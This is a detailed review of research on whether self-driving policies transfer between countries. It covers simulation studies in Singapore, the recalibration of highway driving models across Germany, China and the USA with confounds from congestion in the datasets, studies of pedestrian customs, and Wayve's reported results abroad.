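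Wang and colleagues also tested the adapted policy in two other kinds of traffic. When the surrounding cars replayed their recorded paths, NOMAD's success rate dropped, though it stayed far above the unadapted policy's. They suggest that the policy had come to rely on other cars responding when it merged or gave way. When they mixed cars from five separate training runs, the results hardly changed, so the policy hadn't developed signals that only its own copies could follow. But all five runs started from Boston drivers, and the same penalty kept them close to those drivers' behavior, so their compatibility with each other isn't evidence that they would drive well among Singaporeans.

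### Does the adapted policy drive like a local?

Since the success rate measures only arrival, Wang and colleagues also computed a realism score, which compares a policy with recordings of local drivers. The score covers nine features: four describe the car's own motion, three its distance from other road users, including time to collision, and two its position relative to the road's edge. For each feature, the researchers run the policy many times in a simulator and measure how often it behaves as the recorded driver did. If the driver was driving at 8 metres per second at some moment and the policy drives at about that speed in 12 of 32 runs, the likelihood for that moment is 0.375. The final score is a weighted average between 0 and 1, with double weight for collisions and for leaving the road.

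In Singapore, the Boston policy scored 0.680, the policy cloned from Singaporean drivers scored 0.701, and NOMAD scored between 0.757 and 0.770. Recorded human driving, converted into the coarse steps the policy can take, scored 0.806. These scores seem at first to show that NOMAD learned to drive more like Singaporeans than the policy cloned from them did.

The parts of the score changed differently during training. The road-edge part rose from about 0.55 to above 0.87, the part for other vehicles stayed roughly level, and the part for speed, acceleration and steering fell from about 0.51 to 0.42. NOMAD's cars became more realistic overall because they stayed on the road, but they accelerated and turned less like local drivers. One would expect this from a policy that learned on local streets without data on how people drive there.

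The Boston demonstrations still helped. When Wang and colleagues ran self-play on the Singapore map without any human demonstrations, the policy reached its destination 99% of the time, but its realism levelled off between about 0.65 and 0.70. Demonstrations from another country seem to produce more human-like driving than no demonstrations at all.

Local demonstrations added surprisingly little. A policy that first copied the Singaporean clips and then trained through self-play in Singapore did only modestly better than NOMAD. This small gain is weak evidence that little local custom was left to learn, because the score measures custom poorly. It ignores horns, signals and courtesy gestures except where they alter a vehicle's path, and about half the vehicles in a typical test scene are stationary at the start. Wang and colleagues list driving culture and social conventions among the things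 a map alone doesn't capture well.

### Self-play without any demonstrations

If demonstrations carry national habits, a policy trained without them should transfer better between countries. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) at Applied Intuition, a vehicle simulation software company, trained driving policies entirely by self-play. They took road maps from existing datasets and filled them with randomly placed traffic, including parked cars, building sites and jaywalkers. They also varied each vehicle's size, handling and reward weights between episodes.

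They then trained separate policies on five collections of maps and tested each in places it had not necessarily trained in. A policy trained only on American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for a policy whose training maps included Singapore. A third policy, trained on Waymo's American maps, scored 0.753. Even five invented towns from the CARLA driving simulator produced a policy that averaged 0.720 across all the test locations, compared with 0.731 for the best. (These scores use a different version of the realism measure, so they are not comparable with NOMAD's.)

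Each figure rests on only about 100 scenes, which Wu and colleagues consider enough for relative comparisons but not for precise values. With a difference of 0.001, they detected no penalty for leaving Singapore out. A separate safety test supports the same conclusion. In that test, the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths, and each score was the worst of four components. One component was driving in the correct direction, so a policy that drifted to the right in Singapore would have scored badly. The five policies averaged 0.833 there, among the best results for any city.

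The policy is given the direction of traffic, so Wu and colleagues' description of this as left-hand driving that emerges "without explicit supervision" needs qualifying. The policy's input includes the direction of every nearby piece of lane relative to the car. The reward also deducts an amount proportional to the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the nearest lane. For a car going the wrong way, that angle is π radians, so at the highest weight the deduction is 0.025 × π, or about 0.08 per step. This adds up to roughly 0.8 per second, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination. The tests also start each car from a recorded position, so in Singapore it begins on the left, facing the correct way.

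The policy therefore needs no information about which side a country drives on, because it only has to follow the arrow attached to each lane. On a map of Singapore, those arrows already match Singaporean law. This is a sensible way to build a driving system, but it depends on a detailed map with correct arrows, and the experiment doesn't show that a policy can work out the local side by watching traffic.

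Demonstrations may carry the driving-side habit. The Boston policy that Wang and colleagues cloned drifted to the right, although its input probably included the arrows. That input had 13 numbers for each nearby piece of road, and their procedure for mirroring maps treats lane orientation separately. In recordings from Boston, keeping right and following the arrows nearly always lead to the same steering, so cloning does not favor the arrows. The same is true of self-play on American maps, but the policies of Wu and colleagues still learned to follow the arrows. They credit the random variation in vehicles and rewards, but report no run without it.

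The two projects also differ in their rewards, maps and amount of training, and neither made the comparison that would settle the matter. That would require training two policies in Boston with the same reward and amount of practice, one by self-play alone and the other also tied to the behavior of Boston drivers, then moving both to Singapore. Demonstrations are a plausible source of the habit, and the head-on collisions fit that explanation, but nobody has isolated their effect.

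### Turning the film around

Networks that steer directly from camera images receive no arrows showing the direction of each lane. One simple idea is to mirror the footage so that American traffic appears to keep left. Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tested this on Australian motorway footage in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*. They used PilotNet, a small network that predicts the steering angle from a single image, and repeated the experiment with ResNet, a deeper network. For local data, they chose 30,000 varied frames from about five hours of motorway driving in Queensland.

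They compared four ways of training each network. The numbers are mean squared errors in predicting what the Australian drivers did with the steering wheel:

| Training | PilotNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| American film | 343.59 | 359.57 |
| Mirrored American film | 930.03 | 824.27 |
| American film, then Australian film | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| Mirrored American film, then Australian film | 3.51 | 3.88 |

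Mirroring alone more than doubled the error. PilotNet's predicted angles swung between −60° and +80° on roads that required only slight steering. Mehraban and colleagues attribute this to details that make no sense when mirrored, such as writing on road signs.

A simpler cause may be that the steering angles were not reversed when the images were flipped. Flipping an image turns a left-hand bend into a right-hand one, so the recorded steering angle has to change sign too. Mehraban and colleagues describe flipping the images but don't mention reversing the angles. If the angles stayed as they were, the network learned to steer away from every bend. The results fit this explanation, since after mirrored training the predictions of both networks ran in the opposite direction to the drivers' actual steering. For each additional degree the driver steered to one side, PilotNet's prediction shifted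 about half a degree to the other. Reversed road signs could hardly produce such a consistent pattern on motorways. However, with the unmirrored American film, PilotNet's predictions were also weakly linked to the drivers' steering in the wrong direction, so wrong angles may not be the whole explanation.

Fine-tuning on Australian film produced nearly all the improvement. It cut PilotNet's error from 343.59 to 4.17, and starting from mirrored film reduced the error by a further 16% (7% for ResNet). If the errors are in squared degrees, as the plotted angles suggest, that 16% reduction lowered PilotNet's typical error from about 2.0° to 1.9°. The large gain from fine-tuning can't all come from learning to keep left, because the Australian film also came from a different camera and vehicle and showed only motorways. The study didn't test a network trained on the Australian film alone, so it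 is unclear whether the American film contributed anything.

Mehraban and colleagues also measured which parts of the image most influenced the steering. With the American film, 25% of the influence came from the left of the road. Fine-tuning raised this to 41%, and mirroring followed by fine-tuning raised it to 53%. They take these increases as a sign of adaptation to left-hand traffic. But the network trained on mirrored film alone had the highest share, 75%, and the worst steering, so a shift to the left does not by itself prove better driving.

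The study tested its predictions on recorded footage and did not use them to drive a car. Small errors can grow when a car acts on its predictions, as Ross and Bagnell showed for imitation learning in general. For a developer with an existing camera-based system, mirrored footage is at most a slightly better starting point for local fine-tuning, and its steering angles need checking.

### Location codes and written traffic rules

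AnyD, a 2023 model by Zhu and colleagues, was an earlier attempt at a single driving system for many places, and it receives a region code. Its motivating examples include traffic rules as well as customs. New York City, for instance, bans right turns on red, so a policy that learned to make them elsewhere would break the law there.

AnyD turns the camera image into 512 channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. It calculates a weight for every channel from a summary of the image and a list of numbers it has learned for the region. It then uses the weighted channels, the car's speed and a navigation command to determine five points that the car should pass through over the next 2.5 seconds.

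Training could easily favor cities with many recordings over cities with few. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards similar weightings for clips from the same city and different weightings for clips from different cities. When they inspected the trained model, they found that it had learned to distinguish left-hand from right-hand traffic. In the CARLA simulator, where the car's own actions determine what it faces next, their system, AnyD, did over 30% better than comparable systems.

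They also trained a version in which whoever collects the recordings keeps them, along with the list of numbers for each region, and shares only the rest of the model. Somewhat to their surprise, it outperformed the version trained on pooled recordings. This could help a company that can't legally send its recordings abroad.

A driving system may not need recordings of local driving to follow local written rules. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, a 2024 paper by Boyi Li and colleagues, presents LLaDA, which uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to interpret the local traffic code and correct driving plans that violate it. If a car's plan is to turn right on red in New York City, such a system can find the ban in the traffic code and change the plan to waiting.

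Wang and colleagues accept that this works for explicit rules but object that a traffic code leaves out much of what smooth driving requires, such as how to take a tight bend in a narrow lane. They didn't test LLaDA against NOMAD, so the objection rests on argument, but their failure table supports it to some extent, since knowing the traffic code would do little to help a car that drifts off a narrow Singaporean road. NOMAD's reward, however, contains no traffic laws apart from what the map implies, so a text-based check could catch violations that the reward doesn't penalize. The two methods address different problems, and a developer could use both.

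Wu and colleagues later programmed written traffic rules into the simulator and deducted points when a car ran a red light or failed to stop at a stop sign. This gives the policy practice in obeying the rules while it drives, but somebody has to write each rule correctly for each country. As they describe it, a car commits a violation whenever it crosses the stop line on red, which suits New York City but would be too strict in places that allow right turns on red.

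The successors that Wang and colleagues discuss still relied on local recordings. AdaptiveDriver (2025) adjusts a planner made of hand-written rules using a model of local traffic, which researchers must calibrate with recorded journeys from the new city. Wang and colleagues also cite the company Wayve, whose system could drive without local data in cities similar to its training cities but needed demonstrations where traffic patterns were distinctly different. NOMAD removes the need for demonstrations to the extent that the map can replace them. RoCA (2025) still uses demonstrations but selects the most informative local examples for fine-tuning. This approach may also suit informal customs, which a system may have to learn from very little data.

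## Can a driving system learn another country's unwritten customs?

A driving system can adjust to another country's traffic with surprisingly little local data. Whether it also learns the country's customs is much less clear, because the best-known recordings from different countries differ in congestion as well as in who is driving. NOMAD's developers acknowledge that their work doesn't settle the question either.

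### How far do customs differ?

Drivers in different countries follow the car ahead in broadly similar ways. In *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Car-Following Dynamics*, Taourarti, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) compared following and braking in ten open datasets from several countries, covering highways and city streets. Most measures overlapped substantially, but time to collision and time headway differed markedly. Time headway is the number of seconds a car takes to reach the point where the car ahead is now. Drivers in the Chinese datasets kept the shortest distances in every scenario, yet their time to collision was high, at around 16 seconds.

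Those two findings are compatible because time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 8 metres behind another and gaining on it at 0.5 metres per second would take 16 seconds to hit it. Taourarti and colleagues suggest that Chinese drivers have a distinctive way of managing risk. Slow, dense traffic would produce the same pattern without this, since the cars are close together and all move at nearly the same speed. A driver who always keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds leaves a gap of 42 metres at 28 metres per second but only 12 metres at 8 metres per second.

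Taourarti and colleagues also fitted a standard formula for car-following, the Intelligent Driver Model, to American data, and found that it performed much worse on data from elsewhere. The formula gives a driver's acceleration as

a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

Here a is the driver's maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead, and s* the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed. v₀ is hard to estimate from a traffic jam because nobody in it reaches the speed they would like. A model fitted to jammed freeways could therefore fail on an open motorway even if the drivers on both had the same habits. The poor transfer shows that the datasets differ, but culture is only one possible reason.

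The evidence for a difference in custom is stronger for pedestrians. For *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (2017), Pelé, Bellut and colleagues filmed three crossings in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya, all with traffic lights and a 50 km/h speed limit. They analysed 5,445 people crossing, 3,814 of them in France. In Strasbourg, 41.9% crossed against the red light, compared with 2.1% in Nagoya. Among people who reached the kerb while the light was red, the figures were 76.3% and 5.7%.

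This comparison comes closer to isolating custom than the driving data do. The written rule was the same in both cities, none of the crossings had a pedestrian button, and people walked at similar speeds. Wider roads discouraged crossing on red, and one of the Nagoya sites had six lanes, but Pelé and colleagues still found a very large effect of country after accounting for the number of lanes. The cities could differ in how long the lights stay red or how strictly the police fine people. Pelé and colleagues recommend repeating the study at other sites within each country, since one city can't represent a nation.

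Pedestrians in Strasbourg were also twice as likely as those in Nagoya to follow somebody who crossed on red. A car in Strasbourg therefore has more reason to expect others to follow when one person crosses on red. When the light turned green, the first person set off sooner in Strasbourg, but the people behind followed more quickly in Nagoya.

A driving policy cloned from drivers in Nagoya would have few examples of pedestrians crossing on red, which it would meet constantly in Strasbourg. About 15 of every 20 people who reach the kerb on red in Strasbourg would cross before the light changed, compared with about one of every 20 in Nagoya. Most of those 15 presumably pick a safe gap, but the car has to predict which gap each of them will take, whether or not it should accommodate people who break the rules. A policy cloned in Strasbourg and moved to Nagoya might slow down at green lights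 for pedestrians who intend to wait.

### Splitting driving into a shared part and a local part

One way to adapt a policy with little data is to change only the part that varies between countries. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) try this for highway driving in Germany, China and the United States. They define driving culture as an informal, collective pattern among local drivers that goes beyond obeying regulations, which is close to custom. Their method divides driving into an archetype, which they assume all drivers share, and a list of 12 numbers that represents the local culture.

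The method describes the immediate consequences of taking action a in situation s with 12 numbers, Φ(s, a). The list for the local culture, w, gives each consequence a weight. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the reward for that moment:

R(s, a) = Φ(s, a) · w

An action also affects what happens afterwards, so the method adds up later consequences, with each step counting 10% less than the one before:

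Ψ(s, a) = E[Φ(s₀, a₀) + 0.9 Φ(s₁, a₁) + 0.81 Φ(s₂, a₂) + …]

This Ψ is the archetype. The total value of an action is then Q(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) · w.

An invented example with two consequences, progress and room to the car ahead, shows how changing the weights w changes behaviour. Suppose that holding speed scores 6 for progress and 2 for room, while easing off scores 3 and 6. With weights of 1 and 1, easing off scores higher, by 9 to 8. With weights of 2 and 0.5, holding speed scores higher, by 13 to 9. The driver acts differently in the two cases even though the archetype is the same. In the real system, a neural network learns the consequences, which have no such convenient names.

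Lu and colleagues first set all 12 weights to 1 and trained the network for Ψ on the full German data. They then froze the network and adjusted only the 12 weights, w, to fit recordings from each new country. Fitting 12 numbers takes far less data than training a network. They used 1.33% of the Chinese data and 2.2% of the American data, or roughly 87 and 111 kilometres of driving if the percentages refer to distance.

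The training procedure cannot guarantee that the terms "archetype" and "culture" accurately describe what the model learns. Training minimises the squared difference between the model's acceleration and the recorded driver's, as in behaviour cloning, so the 12 weights change in whatever way best reproduces local acceleration. The model receives only the car's own speed, its last acceleration and its time to collision with neighbours in eight directions, so it has no information about lanes, signs or speed limits. If a lower speed limit makes local drivers slower, the model can account for that only through w or the movements of nearby cars.

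The archetype contains German habits too. Because the German weights are all 1 by definition, anything peculiar to German drivers has to go into Ψ during training. Ψ also depends on what happens after each action, which in the training data is what German drivers did next. If drivers near Cologne habitually make room for merging cars, the frozen network may predict the same in China, where recalibration can change the weight of that prediction but can't replace it with a new one.

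The model's input includes the car's last acceleration, so the model may predict the next acceleration mostly by repeating the last one, which is known as the copycat problem. A small prediction error is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned how drivers respond to each other.

### How well did recalibration work?

Lu and colleagues compared the recalibrated model with the original German one and with networks trained only on local data. For 100 random cases from each country, they measured how much each model's time to collision differed from the recorded drivers'. The table shows the root-mean-square error in seconds.

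| Model | China | USA |
|---|---|---|
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| German model, recalibrated with 1.33% or 2.2% of local data | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| Local network, 80% of local data | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Local network, 30% of local data | 8.0 | 11.4 |

Recalibration cut the error by two thirds in China and by more than nine tenths in the United States. The recalibrated model also matched how often the recorded drivers changed lanes. In China, 32% of its trajectories included a lane change, compared with 53% for a local network trained on 5% of the data.

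The comparison with local networks is not entirely fair, because those networks are LSTMs, a general-purpose design for sequences, while the German model has a different structure. The table's results therefore reflect both the knowledge transferred from Germany and the different kind of model. Training Lu and colleagues' own model from scratch, once on the same small local sample and once on all the local data, would separate the two effects. Without that comparison, their reported 98.67% reduction in local data is only the share of the Chinese recordings that they left out of recalibration.

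Lu and colleagues also measure time to collision in an unusual way. The ordinary measure applies only when two vehicles are getting closer. Theirs ignores whether the gap is opening or closing, adds a sideways component and averages the result over up to eight neighbours. A car 20 metres ahead that is pulling away at 2 metres per second counts as 10 seconds from collision, even though it will never be hit. Matching this average shows that the model keeps a similar balance of distance and relative speed to nearby vehicles as local drivers do, but not that it is equally careful to avoid collisions.

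In the United States, recalibrating the German model cut the error in speed from 2.3 to 0.09 m/s, but the error in acceleration rose from 0.4 to 0.46 m/s². In China, recalibration reduced both errors, from 0.13 to 0.004 m/s for speed and from 0.7 to 0.02 m/s² for acceleration.

Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. After recalibration for China, the fastest third of the cars travelled 0.3 metres per second too fast on average, which is inconsistent with a typical error of 0.004 across all drivers. The 0.004 may instead compare the shapes of two distributions. Lu and colleagues also report identical errors in forward acceleration for an example in China and one in the United States, 0.0054 m/s² with recalibration and 0.0532 m/s² for the local network. Two different drives are unlikely to produce identical errors by chance. The large fall in the time-to-collision error is the best evidence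 that recalibration works, but it rests on 100 cases per country and needs replication.

### Open motorways and traffic jams

Lu and colleagues report that German drivers mostly travelled at 15 to 45 metres per second (54 to 162 km/h), while drivers in the other two countries mostly travelled at 0 to 25 metres per second. They present this as one of the significant differences across the three cultures, but the circumstances of the recordings suggest a simpler explanation.

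Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) collected the German data, *The highD Dataset*, by flying a drone beside motorways at six sites near Cologne in 2017 and 2018. They recorded between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. in sunny, windless weather, on roads with two or three lanes in each direction. Average speeds clustered around 80 km/h for trucks and 120 km/h for cars. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which drew test scenarios from these recordings, notes that they contain mainly fast driving and that a similar dataset with traffic jams would have suited that purpose better.

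The American data, NGSIM, come from two rush hours in California in 2005. The Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) covers a freeway in Los Angeles from 7:50 to 8:35 on a June morning. Its *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) covers another in Emeryville, near San Francisco, for 45 minutes between 4:00 and 5:30 on an April afternoon. Both recordings show congestion building to its peak.

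The Chinese data that Lu and colleagues call Dji are AD4CHE, the Aerial Dataset for China's Congested Highways and Expressways. *PPTNet* (2025), a study of traffic prediction, reports an average speed of 29.25 km/h in AD4CHE, compared with 100.67 km/h in highD. According to DroneNR's *ZYT AD4CHE drone dataset* (2024), the recordings cover 6,540.7 kilometres of driving at no more than 80 km/h. That distance matches the 6,541 kilometres that Lu and colleagues give for their Chinese data.

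| | highD (Germany) | AD4CHE (China) | NGSIM (USA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Six sites near Cologne | 11 road segments in several cities | One freeway in Los Angeles, one in Emeryville |
| Recording time | 16.5 hours | 5.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Traffic | Mostly fast | Mostly congested | Rush hour, up to full congestion |
| Average speed | 101 km/h | 29 km/h | 29 km/h |

Krajewski and colleagues report that NGSIM contains 5,071 kilometres of driving in 174 vehicle-hours, which gives an American average speed of about 29 km/h, almost exactly the same as the Chinese average. Lu and colleagues set out to compare three cultures, but one of their datasets came from open motorways and the other two came from traffic jams.

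Speed limits explain less of the gap than congestion does. The limit at the American sites was 105 km/h, yet no vehicle averaged more than 75 km/h, so something other than the limit held drivers back. A limit may account for the top speed of 80 km/h in the Chinese data, but not for the average of 29 km/h. Limits matter more in other comparisons. *Speed Limit* (2023), which examines speeding in several countries, uses a Japanese expressway with a limit of 60 km/h and a Florida freeway with a limit of 98 km/h. Any difference in raw speeds between those two roads would largely reflect their different limits.

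Lu and colleagues' results support the congestion explanation. They sorted the drivers in the Chinese recordings into three equal groups, which averaged 2.3, 6.7 and 15.1 metres per second. The unchanged German model averaged 2.2, 6.5 and 15.4 in the same traffic. It had learned from drivers who rarely went below 15 metres per second, but it still drove slowly behind a queue of slow cars. The current speed is one of its inputs, so it may just have kept to the speed at which each test began. In either case, it came close to the Chinese drivers' speeds without needing to learn a Chinese custom.

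Lane changes show the same problem. Krajewski and colleagues count 0.10 lane changes per vehicle in highD and 0.45 in NGSIM, and attribute the difference partly to lower traffic density and fewer lanes in Germany. The American freeways had five or six lanes in each direction, and a driver of any nationality has fewer reasons to change lanes on a road with two lanes than on one with six. Trucks also made up about a fifth of the traffic in Germany but only 3% in the United States.

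Measurement errors may also look like differences in driving. The American drivers in Lu and colleagues' data have average accelerations of 1.1 to 1.4 m/s², compared with 0.20 to 0.39 m/s² for the Chinese drivers, who drove at similarly low speeds. American drivers may be jerkier in traffic jams, but Krajewski and colleagues warn that the original NGSIM data contain numerous tracking errors, including unrealistic accelerations and vehicles that appear to collide. If those errors remained, recalibration fitted the model to faults in the recordings, which might be why its acceleration error didn't fall.

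The 12 weights may still reflect some local custom. Drivers in Chinese and Californian jams may well behave differently from German drivers in a jam, and recalibration may have picked up some of that, but the German data contain too few jams to tell. If the weights instead represent congestion, a car with the "Chinese" setting would drive badly on an empty Chinese motorway at night, and a German car would need much the same setting in a jam outside Cologne. A developer would then have to change settings according to traffic rather than country.

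The national labels are also too broad for the data. The "USA" data consist of an hour and a half of Californian traffic, recorded more than a decade before the German data. Even a perfect result on highways would cover only part of the problem, because following the car ahead involves little of the negotiation over who goes first that is often needed at junctions and pedestrian crossings.

### A pedestrian model retrained for drivers who yield

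Another approach is to simulate a local convention and let a policy learn to behave under it. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) did this for pedestrians in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*. They built an artificial pedestrian for the CARLA simulator that learned to cross the road from rewards, without recordings of people. Developers can use it to test cars against a more lifelike pedestrian than one that follows a fixed path.

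The rewards create a trade-off between safety and speed. The pedestrian gains 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 if a car hits it. It loses 0.02 for every tenth of a second that passes and 3 for coming within three metres of a vehicle. It also loses a little for running or stepping back. Wang, Ebel and colleagues gave the pedestrian human limits too. It observes only the two nearest approaching cars in each lane, judges their distance imperfectly, reconsiders its action every 0.3 seconds and needs about another third of a second to carry it out.

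During training, drivers in the simulator did not give way to pedestrians, although they sometimes stopped for lights or other cars. In 10,000 test crossings on the training map, the trained pedestrian crossed successfully in 82.3% of cases, never crossed in 10.2% and was hit in 7.5%. CARLA's built-in pedestrian was hit in 23.3%. On a new map with similar traffic, the trained pedestrian's success rate hardly changed, but collisions rose to 9.5%. Further training on that map reduced them to 8.2%.

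Wang, Ebel and colleagues then moved the pedestrian to a setting where drivers were much more willing to yield, which they describe as a different traffic norm. Collisions were already rare there before any further training. After that training, the pedestrian hesitated less, turned back less often and walked across more smoothly instead of running or crossing lane by lane. A policy can therefore adapt to a convention that researchers have built into a simulator.

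The setting was invented, not modeled on a particular country. It also combined stronger yielding with lower speeds and fewer cars, so the pedestrian may have learned to walk calmly because drivers stopped for it or because it had longer gaps to walk through. In the original setting, heavier traffic alone multiplied the odds of hesitation by almost 12 at each step from low to medium to high density. Isolating the convention would require holding speed and density constant and changing only how often drivers yield.

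The move was also in the safer direction. A pedestrian who learned to wait for gaps loses only some time by misjudging drivers who stop. The experiment didn't include the much more dangerous reverse move, in which a pedestrian who learned that drivers stop meets drivers who don't. The model also couldn't reproduce the difference between Strasbourg and Nagoya, because it doesn't receive the colour of the traffic light. Wang, Ebel and colleagues leave signals and cultural background to later work.

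With this approach, developers don't need to record local pedestrians making dangerous crossings. But they still need someone to measure how often local drivers yield, at what speeds and to whom, and put those figures into the simulator. If the figures are wrong, the simulated pedestrian will adapt to driving habits that don't match the country's real ones, and any car trained against it will learn to expect the wrong behavior from pedestrians.

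### What would a test of custom alone look like?

A convincing test would hold the road, the rules and the traffic constant and vary only the people. Researchers can approximate this by matching similar moments in recordings from two countries. They could select every moment when a driver and the car ahead are both travelling at 8 metres per second, on roads with the same speed limit and number of lanes, and compare the gaps that drivers leave in each country. If Chinese drivers leave 8 metres and German drivers leave 12, congestion can no longer explain the difference.

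Suitable recordings exist. *Vehicle trajectory dataset from drone videos including off-ramp and congested traffic* (Berghaus, Lamberty and colleagues, 2024) provides data on traffic jams from a German research group. Tongji University's *MAGIC Dataset* covers an expressway in Shanghai around the morning peak, so it is a better match than highD for the morning rush hour in Los Angeles. *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) covers freeway and city traffic in Nanjing, filmed by 16 drones. Researchers would need to process all the recordings in the same way so that differences in tracking aren't mistaken for differences in driving.

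The test also needs several sites in each country. Suppose the average gap in matched traffic is 12 metres at one German site, 9 at another and 10 at a site in China. The two German sites then differ more from each other than either does from the Chinese site, so it would be a mistake to call the difference between the countries national.

To check what recalibration adjusts for, researchers could train Lu and colleagues' model on fast German traffic, then recalibrate it on a small sample from a German traffic jam. If the error falls by about as much as it did for China, the 12 weights mostly adjust for congestion. If it falls much less, the case for a cultural difference is stronger.

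Driving simulators allow closer control. In *Analyses on the heterogeneity of carfollowing behaviour*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2020) had 20 Chinese and 21 German participants follow the same simulated car through two scenarios. The car drove fast and then braked in the first, and kept changing speed before braking in the second. The German group had a higher minimum desired safety margin in the first scenario, and the Chinese participants varied more among themselves in how sensitively they accelerated in the second. Four of the five measures of driving behaviour depended on the scenario. Some differences between the groups remained with the road held constant, but they were specific to the situation and nothing like the gap between 29 and 101 km/h.

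The study had only 41 participants, and they faced no risk of injury in the simulator. The car ahead also followed a script, so the study measured how people respond to another vehicle, not how two drivers coordinate with each other. To study that, researchers could connect several simulators and put a robot car among human drivers who can react to it. They would train two policies of the same design, one for each country, on equal amounts of data from that country, then test each policy among drivers from both countries on an identical road. The figures below are invented and show how often somebody has to brake hard in 100 merges.

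| | Among German drivers | Among Chinese drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on German drivers | 2 | 6 |
| Policy trained on Chinese drivers | 5 | 3 |

The cost of being away from home is the average of the two mismatched cells minus the average of the two matched ones:

(6 + 5) / 2 − (2 + 3) / 2 = 3 extra hard-braking events per 100 merges

A policy that is worse overall has more hard braking in both columns, and drivers who are harder to merge with cause more of it in both rows. This calculation cancels out both effects, as long as they are additive, and leaves the mismatch between the habits a policy learned and the habits of the people around it.

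Researchers could then recalibrate each policy with a small local sample and measure how much of the performance lost between countries returns. Merges, junctions without lights and pedestrian crossings would make the best test scenes, because people there depend most on a shared expectation of who will give way.

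## What have companies found when they took self-driving cars abroad?

Several companies now run self-driving cars on public roads abroad, but they publish far less about the results than researchers do. Wayve, a British company, reports that 500 hours of American driving recordings brought its system close to its level in Britain. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has people drive its cars in a new country for months before the cars drive themselves. The results the companies have released don't show whether the cars kept any habits from the countries where they first learned to drive. Passengers and journalists have described failures in several places, but none clearly comes from a custom the car learned in another country.

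### Wayve's first move, from Britain to America

Wayve trains one neural network to drive a car using data from its sensors. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London* describes the system as learning from experience, without detailed local maps or rigidly programmed responses. Its cars must therefore have learned from recordings of British traffic to keep left. In October 2024, MIT Technology Review's *How Wayve's driverless cars will meet one of their biggest challenges yet* reported that Wayve would also begin testing around San Francisco, where the system would have to drive on the right.

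EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports Wayve's finding that its system, which had never encountered traffic on the right, performed worse in the first American test than in Britain. Training on 100 hours of American driving improved its performance fivefold, and another 400 hours led to a 40-fold improvement. Wayve gathered all 500 hours in eight weeks. EV Magazine describes the final performance as equal to the British level, while James (2025), in *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, describes it as approaching that level.

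Neither account specifies what improved 40-fold. If it was the distance between interventions by the person supervising the car, it could have risen from 1 kilometre to 40, or from 100 to 4,000. Someone who commutes 40 kilometres a day would have to take over daily in the first case and a few times a year in the second. It is also unclear whether the 40-fold improvement is measured from the first test or from the level after 100 hours. If it is measured from the level after 100 hours, the total improvement would be 200-fold (5 × 40).

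On the more modest reading, the car's performance when it arrived in America was one fortieth of its British level, or 2.5%. This drop isn't directly comparable with the 13-point gap between the foreign and local policies in Wang and colleagues' simulated Singapore, because the distance a car drives between interventions can fall sharply while the share of short trips it completes barely changes. A car that needs help every 10 kilometres instead of every 400 will still complete nearly all trips of a few hundred metres.

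The system also learned many things at once from the American recordings. Written law covers keeping right and turning right on red. Merging from a short slip road depends on the road's design and on whether other drivers make room. At a four-way stop, the law sets the order, but drivers often wave each other on when it is unclear who should go first. Wayve tested such skills separately and reported that pass rates rose as the American data grew from 10 to 500 hours. The four-way stop results might reveal something about custom, but only if Wayve explained what counts as a pass.

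### Germany and Japan

Wayve next tested the system in Germany, and later in Japan. EVMagz, a news site on electric vehicles, gives the company's Japanese results.

| Stage | Local data in training | Performance, according to Wayve |
|---|---|---|
| First test in the United States | None | Below the British level |
| United States, after training | 500 hours | 40 times better, close to the British level |
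| First test in Germany | None | 3 times the first American test |
| Japan, after one month | 1% | Twice as good as at the start |
| Japan, after three months and further optimisation | 2% | Up to 275% better |

If the first three rows share a scale, the system began in Germany at 7.5% of its British level. It had already learned from driving in two countries, so experience there helped but fell far short of replacing German data. Wayve soon began refining the system with recordings from Germany.

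Wayve attributes the better start in Germany to more varied training data. But the system may have done better only because it had already adapted from left-hand to right-hand traffic in America, and Germans also drive on the right.

Germany could also have shown whether the system carried over an American habit. The system had just learned to turn right on red after stopping, which is generally legal in the United States but allowed in Germany only where there is a green arrow sign. Neither EV Magazine nor James reports how it behaved at German red lights.

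Wayve reports that training on British, American and German data together worked better in every region than training on local data alone. This counts against the worry that a policy trained on several countries will blur their customs, but an average can hide rare errors. Suppose a custom matters in 1% of recorded moments, and pooling the data doubles the error there but cuts it by 5% everywhere else. The overall error then falls by about 4% (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.96), even though the car drives worse when the custom matters.

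The Japanese figures are harder to interpret. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* explains that the first doubling was in an internal company metric. The local share of 1% could also be a lot of driving. If Wayve had trained on 100,000 hours in total, 1% would be 1,000 hours, twice what it used in America.

Wayve also reported gains of up to 210% in the United States, 190% in Germany and 150% in Britain from the same round of work. Britain was the system's home, so moving to a new country can't explain the gain there. The British gain of 150% means 2.5 times the old level, and the Japanese gain of 275% means 3.75 times. If all the figures start from comparable points, general improvements could account for a factor of 2.5 in Japan, leaving a factor of 1.5 (3.75 / 2.5) for anything specific to Japan. Japan also drives on the left, so the system had already trained on left-side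 driving in Britain.

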